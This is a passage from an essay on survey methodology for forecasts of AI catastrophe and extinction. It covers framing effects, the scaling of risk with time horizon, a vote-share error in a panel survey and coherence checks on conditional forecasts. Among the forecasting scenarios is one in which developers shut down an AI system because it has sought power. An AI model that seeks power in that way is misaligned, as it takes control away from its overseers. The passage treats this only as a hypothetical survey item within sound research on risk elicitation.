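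Severity has no equivalent of the constant-hazard formula, but the panel's forecasts for a milder event allow a rough comparison. A catastrophe requires over 800 million deaths, more than 16 million times the 50 that qualify an event as major harm. The median expert gave major harm a 62% chance by 2050 and a catastrophe between 1% and 5%, depending on the scenario. If the expected number of events fell by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in deaths, these forecasts would imply a fall of only a third to a half each time.

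That decline is very slow, which may mean that people compress the scale. But the smaller event can also qualify on damage alone, and respondents most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such failures don't obviously grow into the deaths of 800 million people, so the two forecasts may describe separate dangers rather than different severities of the same danger. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that some respondents expected smaller disasters to trigger protective measures before anything reached the 10% threshold, so they would see a major harm event as partly protecting against the catastrophe.

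Changing the period and the severity together makes the result nearly impossible to interpret. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wide set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The median forecast was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group. Extending the groups' forecasts for existential catastrophe by 2100 to the full thousand years, at a constant hazard, would give about 1.5% for the skeptics and 94% for the concerned group.

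Some of the skeptics' increase must come from the milder outcomes. Timing matters too. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant, so a forecast that stops in 2100 leaves out most of what a skeptic would see as the dangerous period.

### Stronger and weaker conditions

After the tournament, a survey asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The survey also asked about "transformative AI", defined by a 15% jump in world output, the same criterion the adversarial collaboration used for explosive growth.

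| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters gave the same answers whether the condition was an economic boom or machines that can do every job. This looks like insensitivity to the strength of the condition, since the boom seems weaker. But the two definitions overlap a great deal, and a superforecaster might think that only AGI could cause such a boom.

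Hadshar notes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast for 2100 when they assumed AGI. But the unconditional question was about extinction caused by AI, while the conditional one was about "human extinction", with no cause specified. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from *any* cause by 2100 was 1%, the same as their later answer given AGI. If they read the conditional question literally, assuming AGI may hardly have changed their forecast.

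The groups differed more clearly over the extra century. If AGI arrived in 2050, a period ending in 2200 would be three times as long as one ending in 2100, so a constant hazard would raise a 1% risk by 2100 to 3% by 2200, which is what the superforecasters estimated. It would raise the experts' 6% to 17%, but they estimated 7%. Either they paid little attention to the later date, or they thought humanity would be fairly safe if it survived the first few decades.

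In the 2026 panel, the experts' probability of catastrophe is 12.5 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2030, but 5 times as high for both 2050 and 2100. The ratio would arguably be lower for 2100 than for 2050, because a world that progresses slowly until 2030 has seventy more years to catch up. Respondents did argue that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, which could do permanent damage. Still, the identical ratios for 2050 and 2100 suggest that some of them may have applied a single multiplier to their slow-progress estimates.

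Their forecasts of cybercrime suggest something similar. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to be 52% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress in 2031, and 24% higher in 2026. The survey took place about five months into 2026, so if losses in those months were the same in both scenarios, losses over the rest of the year would have to be roughly 40% higher under rapid progress. Yet the scenarios describe the difference in AI progress only at the end of 2030. The experts may have reasoned that rapid progress by 2030 would mean progress was already faster in 2026, but a 40% difference is a lot to infer from that.

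### Why separate groups are a stronger test

In both the panel and the tournament, the same people answered for all three dates. Someone who sees 2030, 2050 and 2100 in a row can tell that the estimates ought to increase, and can increase them without thinking about AI. The increase therefore shows that people noticed the dates, but not that they would have taken the date into account if they had seen only one. Seeing all three dates doesn't always produce an increase, since one tournament participant recalled others who thought an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050.

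Tetlock illustrates the difference with two questions about a flood that kills at least 1,000 people somewhere in North America in the next thirty years. One covers any such flood, while the other covers only a flood caused by an earthquake that makes a dam collapse. The second makes a better story but is necessarily less likely. People who see both versions can notice that the first includes the second, but people who see only the second may judge the story instead of the probability.

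A regulator usually asks experts only one version of a question. If it asks for the probability of catastrophe by 2050, the answer needs to reflect that date even though the experts don't also see a question about 2100. To test whether experts' answers about AI risk depend on the date in this situation, a researcher would randomly give some experts the earlier date and others the later one, as Mellers did with the Assad question.

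Such a test needs more people than most AI risk studies have had. If experts' estimates typically differ from the group's average by a factor of ten, a researcher would need about 70 experts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference between dates at the 5% significance level. The tournament's AI catastrophe question had 30 experts in total. Asking each person about both dates requires far fewer people because it removes differences between people from the comparison, so a reasonable design would ask each expert about one date, chosen at random, and about the other date later. The first answers would test scope sensitivity, and each person's two answers together would show whether they were coherent.

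### Very small probabilities

For probabilities far below 1%, the main decision is often how many zeros to write. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, Participant 21's two revisions removed two zeros, a hundredfold change. At a constant hazard, extending the period from 8 years to 78 changes such a probability only about tenfold, or by one zero. A forecaster who is unsure of two zeros can therefore hardly express the effect of a longer period, even if they understand it.

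The tournament shows the same uncertainty across people. Organisers identified the 20% of superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.001%, a tenth of the median for all superforecasters. The two medians were much closer for 2100, at 1.82% and 2.13%. The tournament also tested answer formats, and changing the format moved the public's estimates by several orders of magnitude, which is another reason to distrust the exact order of magnitude of very small forecasts.

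Scoring does little to help, because under the quadratic score a person's expected loss from misreporting a belief is the square of the difference between the belief and the report. A probability of 0.01% implies a hundred times as many expected deaths as 0.0001%, but someone who believes the first and reports the second expects to lose only about one hundred-millionth of a point. They therefore have almost no incentive to work out which is right.

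## Effects of question wording and answer format

A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers caused by the wording or answer format of a question that is meant to stay the same. The standard test is to randomly assign each person in a single pool of respondents to one version of the question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in what they know and believe, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the versions caused the difference. Comparing two separate surveys can't establish a framing effect, because different kinds of people may have replied to each.

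This kind of test can't show which version of a question gets more accurate answers. It also works only if the versions mean the same thing, which is hard to ensure with questions about AI.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

Much of the evidence about experts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts first ran in 2016. In October 2023 its staff wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 (roughly 15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers alongside those of 738 researchers surveyed in 2022.

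The researchers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
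|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations appears in three surveys, so it is not a fluke, but it can't be attributed to framing alone because the questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard-to-automate job first probably leads people to give a later date. Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

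In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may also have thought only of physical work when they read "occupations", or have taken the question to be about when employers would adopt the machines. Both versions included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". This instruction is evidently easy to miss, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment. If reviewers with the paper in front of them read it that way, some respondents taking a 15-minute survey probably did too, in which case they were coherent but answered a different question.

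AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations. This makes sense if both answers are noisy measurements of the same belief, but if respondents took the two questions to mean different things, the combined date does not forecast either outcome.

The survey's other test of timing is cleaner because it changed only the form of the answer, not the event or its definition. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

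A person's beliefs about when a milestone will arrive form a single probability curve that rises over time. Asking for the probability at 20 years, or for the year when the probability reaches 50%, should give points on the same curve. Yet for the milestone of all tasks, the group given fixed probabilities reached 50% at 17 years, and the group given fixed years reached it at 34. For a date 20 years away, the two groups' overall estimates therefore fall on opposite sides of 50%.

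It is unclear why fixed years produce later dates. People may dislike giving very high probabilities, so someone who would name a year less than 50 years away for 90% might say only 70% when asked about 50 years ahead. The offered years may also suggest a sensible range. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the published figure of 24 years.

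The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the survey's most striking result, the 13-year shift in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. That shift still looks real, because even the format that produced the later date in 2023 implied a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Comparisons over time are therefore much more trustworthy than the dates themselves, provided the wording stays the same.

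The choice between median and mean also matters more when people answer with a year than with a probability. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers who were asked to predict their colleagues' answer as a year gave a median of about 2050 and a mean of 2074. A few very late years can raise a mean substantially, but extreme answers have less effect on a mean probability because no answer can exceed 100%.

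### Three versions of an extinction question

In the 2023 survey, the researchers also randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI leads to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
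| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of an advanced AI system is one way AI advances could lead to extinction, but there are others, such as someone using AI to make a weapon. The question about control therefore describes a narrower event, which can't be more probable than the broader one. Yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, and the medians in 2022 were the same.

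The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the change in answers. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median doubled even though the share who said 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. The means are better evidence. They differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

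Even so, the result doesn't prove that any particular researcher was incoherent, because nobody in the survey answered both questions. If one person gives 5% to the broad event and another gives 10% to the narrow one, they merely disagree. Random assignment does, however, allow a conclusion about the pool as a whole. If every researcher would have given the narrow event a probability no higher than the broad one, the narrow mean would also have been no higher, apart from chance. Some researchers would therefore probably have broken this rule if asked the two questions on separate occasions. The survey can't identify them, and they might well have corrected themselves on seeing the questions together.

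The higher answer has at least two possible explanations. Naming loss of control gives people a mechanism to picture, and support theory predicts that a more vivid description will seem more probable. Or some respondents may have read the question as conditional and estimated how likely extinction is if humans can't control advanced AI. A hurried reader could easily do this, and a higher number would then be coherent.

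AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same table, namely that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more however the question is worded. This is fair for these three versions, which changed the answer far less than the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" changed the predicted dates. But all three asked for a percentage, and the answer format can matter much more than the wording.

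### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most extreme example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of known probabilities, many of them tiny, and then filled in X in "1 in X". The examples included the chance that a fair coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes a US president (1 in 10 million).

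| Median forecast by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The experiment changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which was responsible. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers between 0 and 100, so people who think an outcome is possible but very unlikely may settle on 1% or 5%. The "1 in X" format has no such lower limit. The examples also give people something to compare extinction with. A respondent who wanted to say 5% would have had to write "1 in 20" and accept that extinction was 15,000 times as likely as dying from lightning. Separating the two explanations would take at least one more group, answering in percentages after seeing the same examples.

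The examples may have pulled answers down too far, just as the percentage scale may have kept them too high, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower figures as the true ones. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that extinction from all causes over most of a century is less likely than a given baby becoming president. Even the tournament's sceptical superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 23,000.

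These respondents were not experts, and whether experts would react the same way is disputed. Grace and colleagues allow that a similar effect might apply "at some scale" to AI researchers, though they expect expertise and quantitative training to reduce it. AI Impacts goes further in its FAQ, arguing that a researcher who really believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. It adds that many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and that it would be odd if those answers were sincere while the 5% answers stood for a tiny probability. It also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not, although they had presumably had more time to come across comparisons with other rare events.

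The first of these arguments depends on people starting with a number and then rounding it. Many probably start with a feeling that the risk is small but real, and look for the part of the scale where such risks seem to belong. The argument about people who have thought more is better. It makes a drop of several hundred thousandfold in AI researchers' estimates hard to believe, but even a tenfold drop would lower a median of 5% to 0.5%, and nothing in the survey rules that out.

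### A predicted vote share is not a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", but the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

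Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the respondents had not given a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Likewise, two respondents could both answer 30% even if one is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and the other is only 51% sure.

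Another forum writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), works out how far apart the figures can be. In a version of that calculation, let p be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress had in fact been rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway if it hadn't. The average share they should expect is

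v = pa + (1 − p)b.

With p = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, this comes to 36%. The expected share is guaranteed to equal p only if the panel is certain to be unanimous and right, so that a is 100% and b is 0%. (It can also match by luck, when the two kinds of mistaken vote cancel out.) Turning the formula round gives the probability that lies behind a stated share:

p = (v − b)/(a − b).

The table applies this to an answer of 23%. The last column uses p as P(c) in the law of total probability, for a respondent who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise.

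| Panel choosing "rapid" if it was | Panel choosing "rapid" if it wasn't | Implied P(c) | Implied P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% | 5.2% |

Three people who gave the same answer could therefore hold overall estimates of 2.3%, 3.8% and 5.2% and all be coherent. A researcher who mistakenly used 23% as P(c) for all three would find a false coherence gap of about 1.5 percentage points in two of them.

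Even this assumes that respondents reported the *average* share they expected. According to titotal, the institute scores the question by squared error, which rewards the average. But a respondent who instead reported the most likely share would say 20% in the example with p = 23%, and at any other p below one half. Few people in the middle of a long survey will work out which of the two the scoring rule rewards.

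Bouchard's clearest example is a question about what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree on the answer, so the most likely percentage is close to 0% or 100%, even for someone who thinks the chance of an eruption is 51%. That person's expected percentage, averaged over both outcomes, would still be 51%. The average matches the probability here because everyone can see whether a volcano has erupted. "Rapid progress", however, is a matter of judgment. If AI in 2030 turned out to be halfway between the moderate and rapid scenarios, the panel might split evenly, and a person who had been certain of that outcome would have answered 50%.

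The institute chose this design because it wants to know which groups forecast well, and in 2030 there may be no agreed fact about which scenario came true, whereas votes can be counted. A co-author of the report called this *intersubjective resolution*, which means settling a question by what a group later judges. The co-author defended presenting the shares as probabilities, as long as the text added that each scenario was only the best match among three.

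Ezra Karger of the institute, whom titotal quotes, also argues that asking forecasters to predict their peers' answers separates each forecaster's own view from the panel's. Even if Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what his peers will say is still useful. But as titotal replies, a single answer can't separate the two. An answer of 50% could come from someone who is undecided about AI and trusts the panel completely, or from someone with firm views about AI who thinks the panel will vote at random.

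By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. Karger also maintained that the point did not greatly affect the results, since the report supported each of its five main findings with several kinds of evidence. titotal accepted that the criticism did not undermine the rest of the report, but noted that only a few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that readers were especially likely to quote this one.

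The correction changed how the results were described, but it could not fix answers from respondents who had misread the question. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario text, and did not end with a reminder of what respondents had to estimate. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. Anyone who took it for a question about the chance of rapid progress would have given an ordinary probability. Nobody knows how many people did this, but the more who did, the closer the original report was to being right.

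### The "slow" scenario as a starting point

Bouchard originally objected that there were only three scenarios and that even the slow one described a good deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, book a family holiday as well as a discerning travel agent, and write a song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major record label. Some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, with occasional help. Bouchard put the chance of all this happening by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000, and noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032.

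Respondents might treat the lowest scenario as the least progress that could reasonably happen and shift all their answers upward, which would be a form of anchoring. The author who replied said that "best matching" covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities, more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and other questions covered a wider range. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

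Events have since weakened part of Bouchard's case. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of the scenario was not wildly ambitious, although the same can't be said of the household robots. But even a realistic scenario can influence people's answers, and Bouchard was right that the size of this effect can't be measured with only one version of a question. Measuring it would require giving a random half of the panel a second version, with a scenario in which AI stalls. The author said that the institute was building tests of framing into the panel's surveys and would publish more about them.

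The slow scenario also complicates forecasts that are conditional on it. Suppose a respondent puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if AI develops as the scenario describes and at practically zero if it stalls, and thinks that half of the futures closest to "slow" are stalls. The correct probability to use in the law of total probability is then 1%, because the condition has to cover all of those futures. Someone who has just read a page describing AI's development will more naturally answer 2%. It is unknown whether the panel's members answered this way.

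### Wording effects on conditional answers

All the framing effects shown so far concern dates or unconditional probabilities. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different versions of the same conditional question, P(U|c), so any claim that wording distorts conditional answers about AI risk is an inference from other kinds of question.

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, almost everyone who answered an extinction question had also answered a conditional one. For the conditional question, respondents had to assume that machines able to do every task would exist at some point, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. The mean was higher, about 16.6%, across the three extinction questions, where respondents assumed nothing.

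The average probability was 9% for an extremely bad outcome if very capable machines exist, but 16.6% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no such condition. Anyone who thinks that extinction would most likely come from very capable machines would expect the first figure to be higher. Nearly the same people answered both questions, so disagreement between groups can't explain the gap. For the averages to be coherent, there must be at least a 7.6% chance that such machines never exist and AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment anyway, which is nearly half of the total risk. A person who held both averages would have to put the risk at 16.6% or more without such machines, against 9% with them. This is possible, since weaker AI could help someone cause a pandemic, and some respondents may not regard losing control of the future as extremely bad. But it seems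 more likely that the format lowered the conditional answers. Dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people of the ways that things could go well, whereas the extinction questions mention only one outcome. Because the condition, the wording and the format all changed at once, the comparison gives reason to suspect a format effect but doesn't establish one.

Answer format could also change how informative a crux appears. A person who starts at 5% can raise that estimate by a factor of 20 at most, because no probability exceeds 100%. Someone who starts at 1 in 15 million could move to 1 in 1,000 after an alarming test result, a 15,000-fold increase. If instead the "1 in X" format shrank P(U) and P(U|c) by the same factor, the relative risk would not change. The tournament's public survey can't show which would happen, because respondents gave only unconditional probabilities.

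## Asking the questions in ways that reduce inconsistency

It is best to catch contradictions in someone's answers while that person is still answering and can say which answer is wrong. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues built such a check into their survey on extinction from AI. They also admit that little experimental evidence exists on how best to ask conditional questions, so the case for most remedies rests on reasoning or studies of other topics.

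### The Conditional Trees procedure

The project began with hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewers asked each person for their P(U), then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise P(U) a lot. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most informative questions would win $1,000. Some people tried to give a baseline such as "very probable if we do nothing", which is actually a conditional probability. Under the interview guide, interviewers should not accept such an answer.

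The interviewers did not ask for P(c) and later regretted it, because P(U) and P(U|c) can't be tested against each other without P(c). The script they recommend to others adds the question, but it also has the interviewer remind people of their P(U) just before asking for P(U|c), which seems likely to encourage anchoring.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then gave P(c) and P(U|c) for each question in about a minute. This screening helped the researchers choose 13 questions for the main survey, including two popular ones from Metaculus. The superforecasters answered all 13, spending about 20 minutes on each, while 11 experts answered three or six.

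The one-minute answers predicted the longer ones poorly. For events due by 2030, the correlation between a superforecaster's quick and slow answers was 0.37 for P(c), 0.2 for P(U|c), and 0.03 for the informativeness of the question, which depends on both. Every superforecaster who gave a quick answer to a question about deep learning revenue treated it as completely uninformative, yet it ranked second for informativeness among the 2030 questions in the main survey. The two sets of answers were two months apart and some of the wording changed, so the difference wasn't all due to extra thought. But anyone who surveys busy experts at a minute per question should expect many of their answers to change.

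### What the automatic check misses

After each question in the main survey, the software tested whether P(U) > P(c)P(U|c). If the answers failed, it prompted the respondent to revise them, but only once. If the revised answers also failed, the respondent could continue, and the researchers asked for another revision after the survey.

McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often gave incoherent answers at first, but they give no figure. The check did some good, then, but it is the weak three-number test described earlier. It can't detect anchoring, or a P(U) that is too high to be consistent with an answer forecasters weren't asked to give.

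Answers can also pass the check when they have implications that the respondent might reject. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, or certain housing or jobs. They said this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. These answers pass because the product of 0.5% and 10% is 0.05%, which is below 0.1%.

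But the answers also imply that the risk is only about 0.05% if the event doesn't happen. Since this person was 99.5% sure that it wouldn't, they should have been almost certain that their estimate would halve by 2030. Perhaps they believed that, but the survey had no question about it. Their answer largely determined which 2030 question the superforecasters appeared to find most informative. The event's average score was 3.55% of the theoretical maximum, and this person contributed about 3.1 of those percentage points.

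The software also tested each event separately, so it could not notice when answers about two events conflicted.

### Tables of joint scenarios

In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered four events together:

- AI shuts many people out of assets, elections or services by 2030.
- Experts conclude by 2030 that pathogens capable of causing extinction will be feasible and fairly cheap to make.
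- AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response fails to reduce the risk.
- Developers shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it has sought power.

Each of the four events either happens or doesn't, which gives 16 combinations. The superforecasters gave the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred. The researchers made sure each person's 16 probabilities added up to 100% and showed them the overall risk their answers implied.

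A smaller table with invented numbers shows why this is a stricter test. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 1%. They give events A and B a 20% chance each, and say that either one would raise the risk to 4%. Both events pass the automatic check, because 20% of 4% is 0.8%. The person then fills in the table:

| Scenario | Probability | Risk of extinction | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
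| A and B | 10% | 5% | 0.50% |
| A only | 10% | 3% | 0.30% |
| B only | 10% | 3% | 0.30% |
| Neither | 70% | 0.3% | 0.21% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.31% |

The table matches the person's answers about A and B exactly, but its total is 1.31%. Even if the risk were zero when neither event happens, the total would be 1.1%, so it can't match the stated 1%.

Two of the seven superforecasters had raised their overall forecasts by the time of this survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. We would expect such increases if the exercise had exposed direct estimates that were too low. But at least seven months had passed since the main survey, and McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the exercise or the news caused the increases. A comparison group that repeated only the overall forecast would have helped separate the two explanations.

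The main drawback is the effort. A table for four events requires 32 numbers, compared with nine if the researcher asks about each event separately, and a table for ten events would require 2,048. The researchers thought even the table for four events was too much to ask of the experts.

A table can also introduce its own bias. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people who divide probability among listed categories tend towards equal shares. With 16 scenarios, an equal share is 6.25%. If the four events were independent, the main survey's average probabilities would imply only about a 0.14% chance of all four happening. They are probably related, so the right figure is higher, but even a small shift towards 6.25% could greatly exaggerate the probability of the worst scenario.

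### Catching mistakes in the arithmetic

Asking for P(U|not c) directly takes much less effort than asking for a full table. It also exposes coherence gaps and makes respondents think about what would follow if the event did not happen.

In a published diagram from the study, the experts' estimated risk of extinction is more than twice as high if AI shuts many people out of services as it is otherwise. A reader, Will Aldred, asked why the experts were so confident, given that such a "warning shot" could alarm governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might have expected little reaction to this kind of event. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration would have been less worried after warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. But the experts never estimated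 the risk without the event. The researchers calculated it, so nobody knows whether the experts would have endorsed the comparison.

*Natural frequencies* replace percentages with counts of cases. The person in the first worked example would imagine 1,000 futures, of which 200 contain the bad test result. Catastrophe follows in 60 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800. That makes 100 catastrophes, but the person's overall estimate of 20% requires 200, and the mismatch is hard to overlook.

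There is good evidence that asking for counts instead of percentages reduces this kind of mistake. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When other people estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made the mistake. The software in *Conditional Trees* checked for this same error.

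Counts don't help a forecaster decide how many of the 200 futures should end in catastrophe, though. They are also awkward for very small risks. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million and the crux at 1% would have to imagine at least 100 million futures to expect one in which both happen, if the crux doesn't change the risk. A "1 in X" scale is more practical for such risks, but the tournament's public survey showed that switching to one can change the answers enormously.

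Less than an hour of training in probability improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11% in the Good Judgment Project, according to a 2016 analysis by Welton Chang and colleagues. But the forecasts were mostly about political events in the near future, and better accuracy does not necessarily mean fewer contradictions. The superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* had far more than an hour's practice and had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration. If they were among those who often gave incoherent answers at first, such brief training is unlikely to make checks unnecessary.

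### Keeping the first answer from influencing the next

Other techniques aim to reduce anchoring. A researcher could ask by what factor the event would change the risk, instead of asking for a new percentage. Respondents would then have to think about the strength of the evidence, rather than start from 20% and pick a number nearby. If a respondent gives the event a 25% chance, the form could add that the factor can't exceed four.

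Asking for factors has problems too. Tripling a risk of 50% gives 150%, so at high probabilities the question should be about odds. People may also choose "double" because it is a convenient factor, just as they choose 10% because it is a convenient percentage. The interviewees in *Conditional Trees* gave percentages, but the changes they described were already modest: the average event multiplied their estimate by 1.89, and the middle half of the factors ran from 1.3 to 2. No study of AI risk described here has compared asking for factors with asking for percentages.

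Randomising the order of questions prevents the same question from always being helped or hurt by its position. McCaslin and colleagues randomised the order within the 2030 questions and within the later ones, but everyone gave P(U) first. The procedure could therefore spread out the influence of one crux on another, but it would not reduce any anchoring on P(U).

The direct way to remove that anchor is to split the experts randomly into two groups. One group gives only P(U), and the other gives P(c), P(U|c) and P(U|not c). The researcher calculates the P(U) implied by each person's answers in the second group, then compares the average with the first group's average. If people are coherent and the order of questions doesn't matter, the two averages should differ only by chance. This method would detect a bias that affects everyone, but it could not identify inconsistent individuals, and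 it would need far more experts than the four to six who answered each question in *Conditional Trees*.

Showing respondents their earlier answers helps them be consistent but makes it harder for them to think afresh. The survey with 16 scenarios displayed each superforecaster's earlier forecasts at the top of the page, which suits a final reconciliation but not a test of anchoring. A sensible order would be to collect and save each answer with the earlier ones hidden, then show respondents how their answers fit together.

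### Do people just change the easiest number?

A prompt tells people that their answers conflict, but not which answer to change. They might simply adjust whichever number is easiest until the message disappears. Suppose a respondent gives P(U) = 1%, P(c) = 50% and P(U|c) = 10%. The product is 5%, so the answers fail. Any of these repairs would pass:

| Repair | P(U) | P(c) | P(U\|c) | Factor by which the event raises the risk |
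|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower P(U\|c) | 1% | 50% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| Lower P(c) | 1% | 9% | 10% | 10 |
| Raise P(U) | 6% | 50% | 10% | 1.7 |

A regulator would draw very different conclusions from the three rows. In the last row, the respondent's probability of extinction is six times the one they first gave.

McCaslin and colleagues don't report which numbers people changed, so their study can't settle the matter. The design may have discouraged the third repair. According to a footnote, respondents could not revise "this forecast" later in the survey. This could mean their own P(U) or their prediction of the experts' P(U), which the superforecasters gave at the same point. If it means their own, anyone who had underestimated the overall risk had to change a different answer to be consistent, even if that answer was right.

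Thoughtless repairs should be detectable. Someone who makes the smallest change that works will end up just inside the limit, with P(c)P(U|c) almost equal to P(U). This implies that extinction almost never happens without the crux, which few people would believe about most cruxes. If many revised answers were just inside the limit, the objection would be largely right. In the adversarial collaboration, the researchers dropped seven sets for implying exactly 0% or 100%, and some of these may have been repairs of this kind.

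The two superforecasters' rough quadrupling of their overall forecasts is modest evidence on the other side. An overall forecast is probably the hardest number for a forecaster to change, since they may have defended it for months. But these two may have changed theirs because of the news.

A better prompt would state what the answers imply. For the superforecaster whose estimate was 0.1%, it could have read, "You are almost certain that your estimate will halve by 2030. Is that what you think?" The researcher could ask for a reason with any revision, and repeat the questions a few weeks later without showing the revised answers. If the contradiction came back, the person had probably revised their answers to pass the software's check without changing their mind. There is little point in asking experts to make purely mechanical corrections, because software can make them after the survey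 by applying the same rule to everyone.

### Revision in a group

In the *Delphi method*, experts answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used it with 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round.

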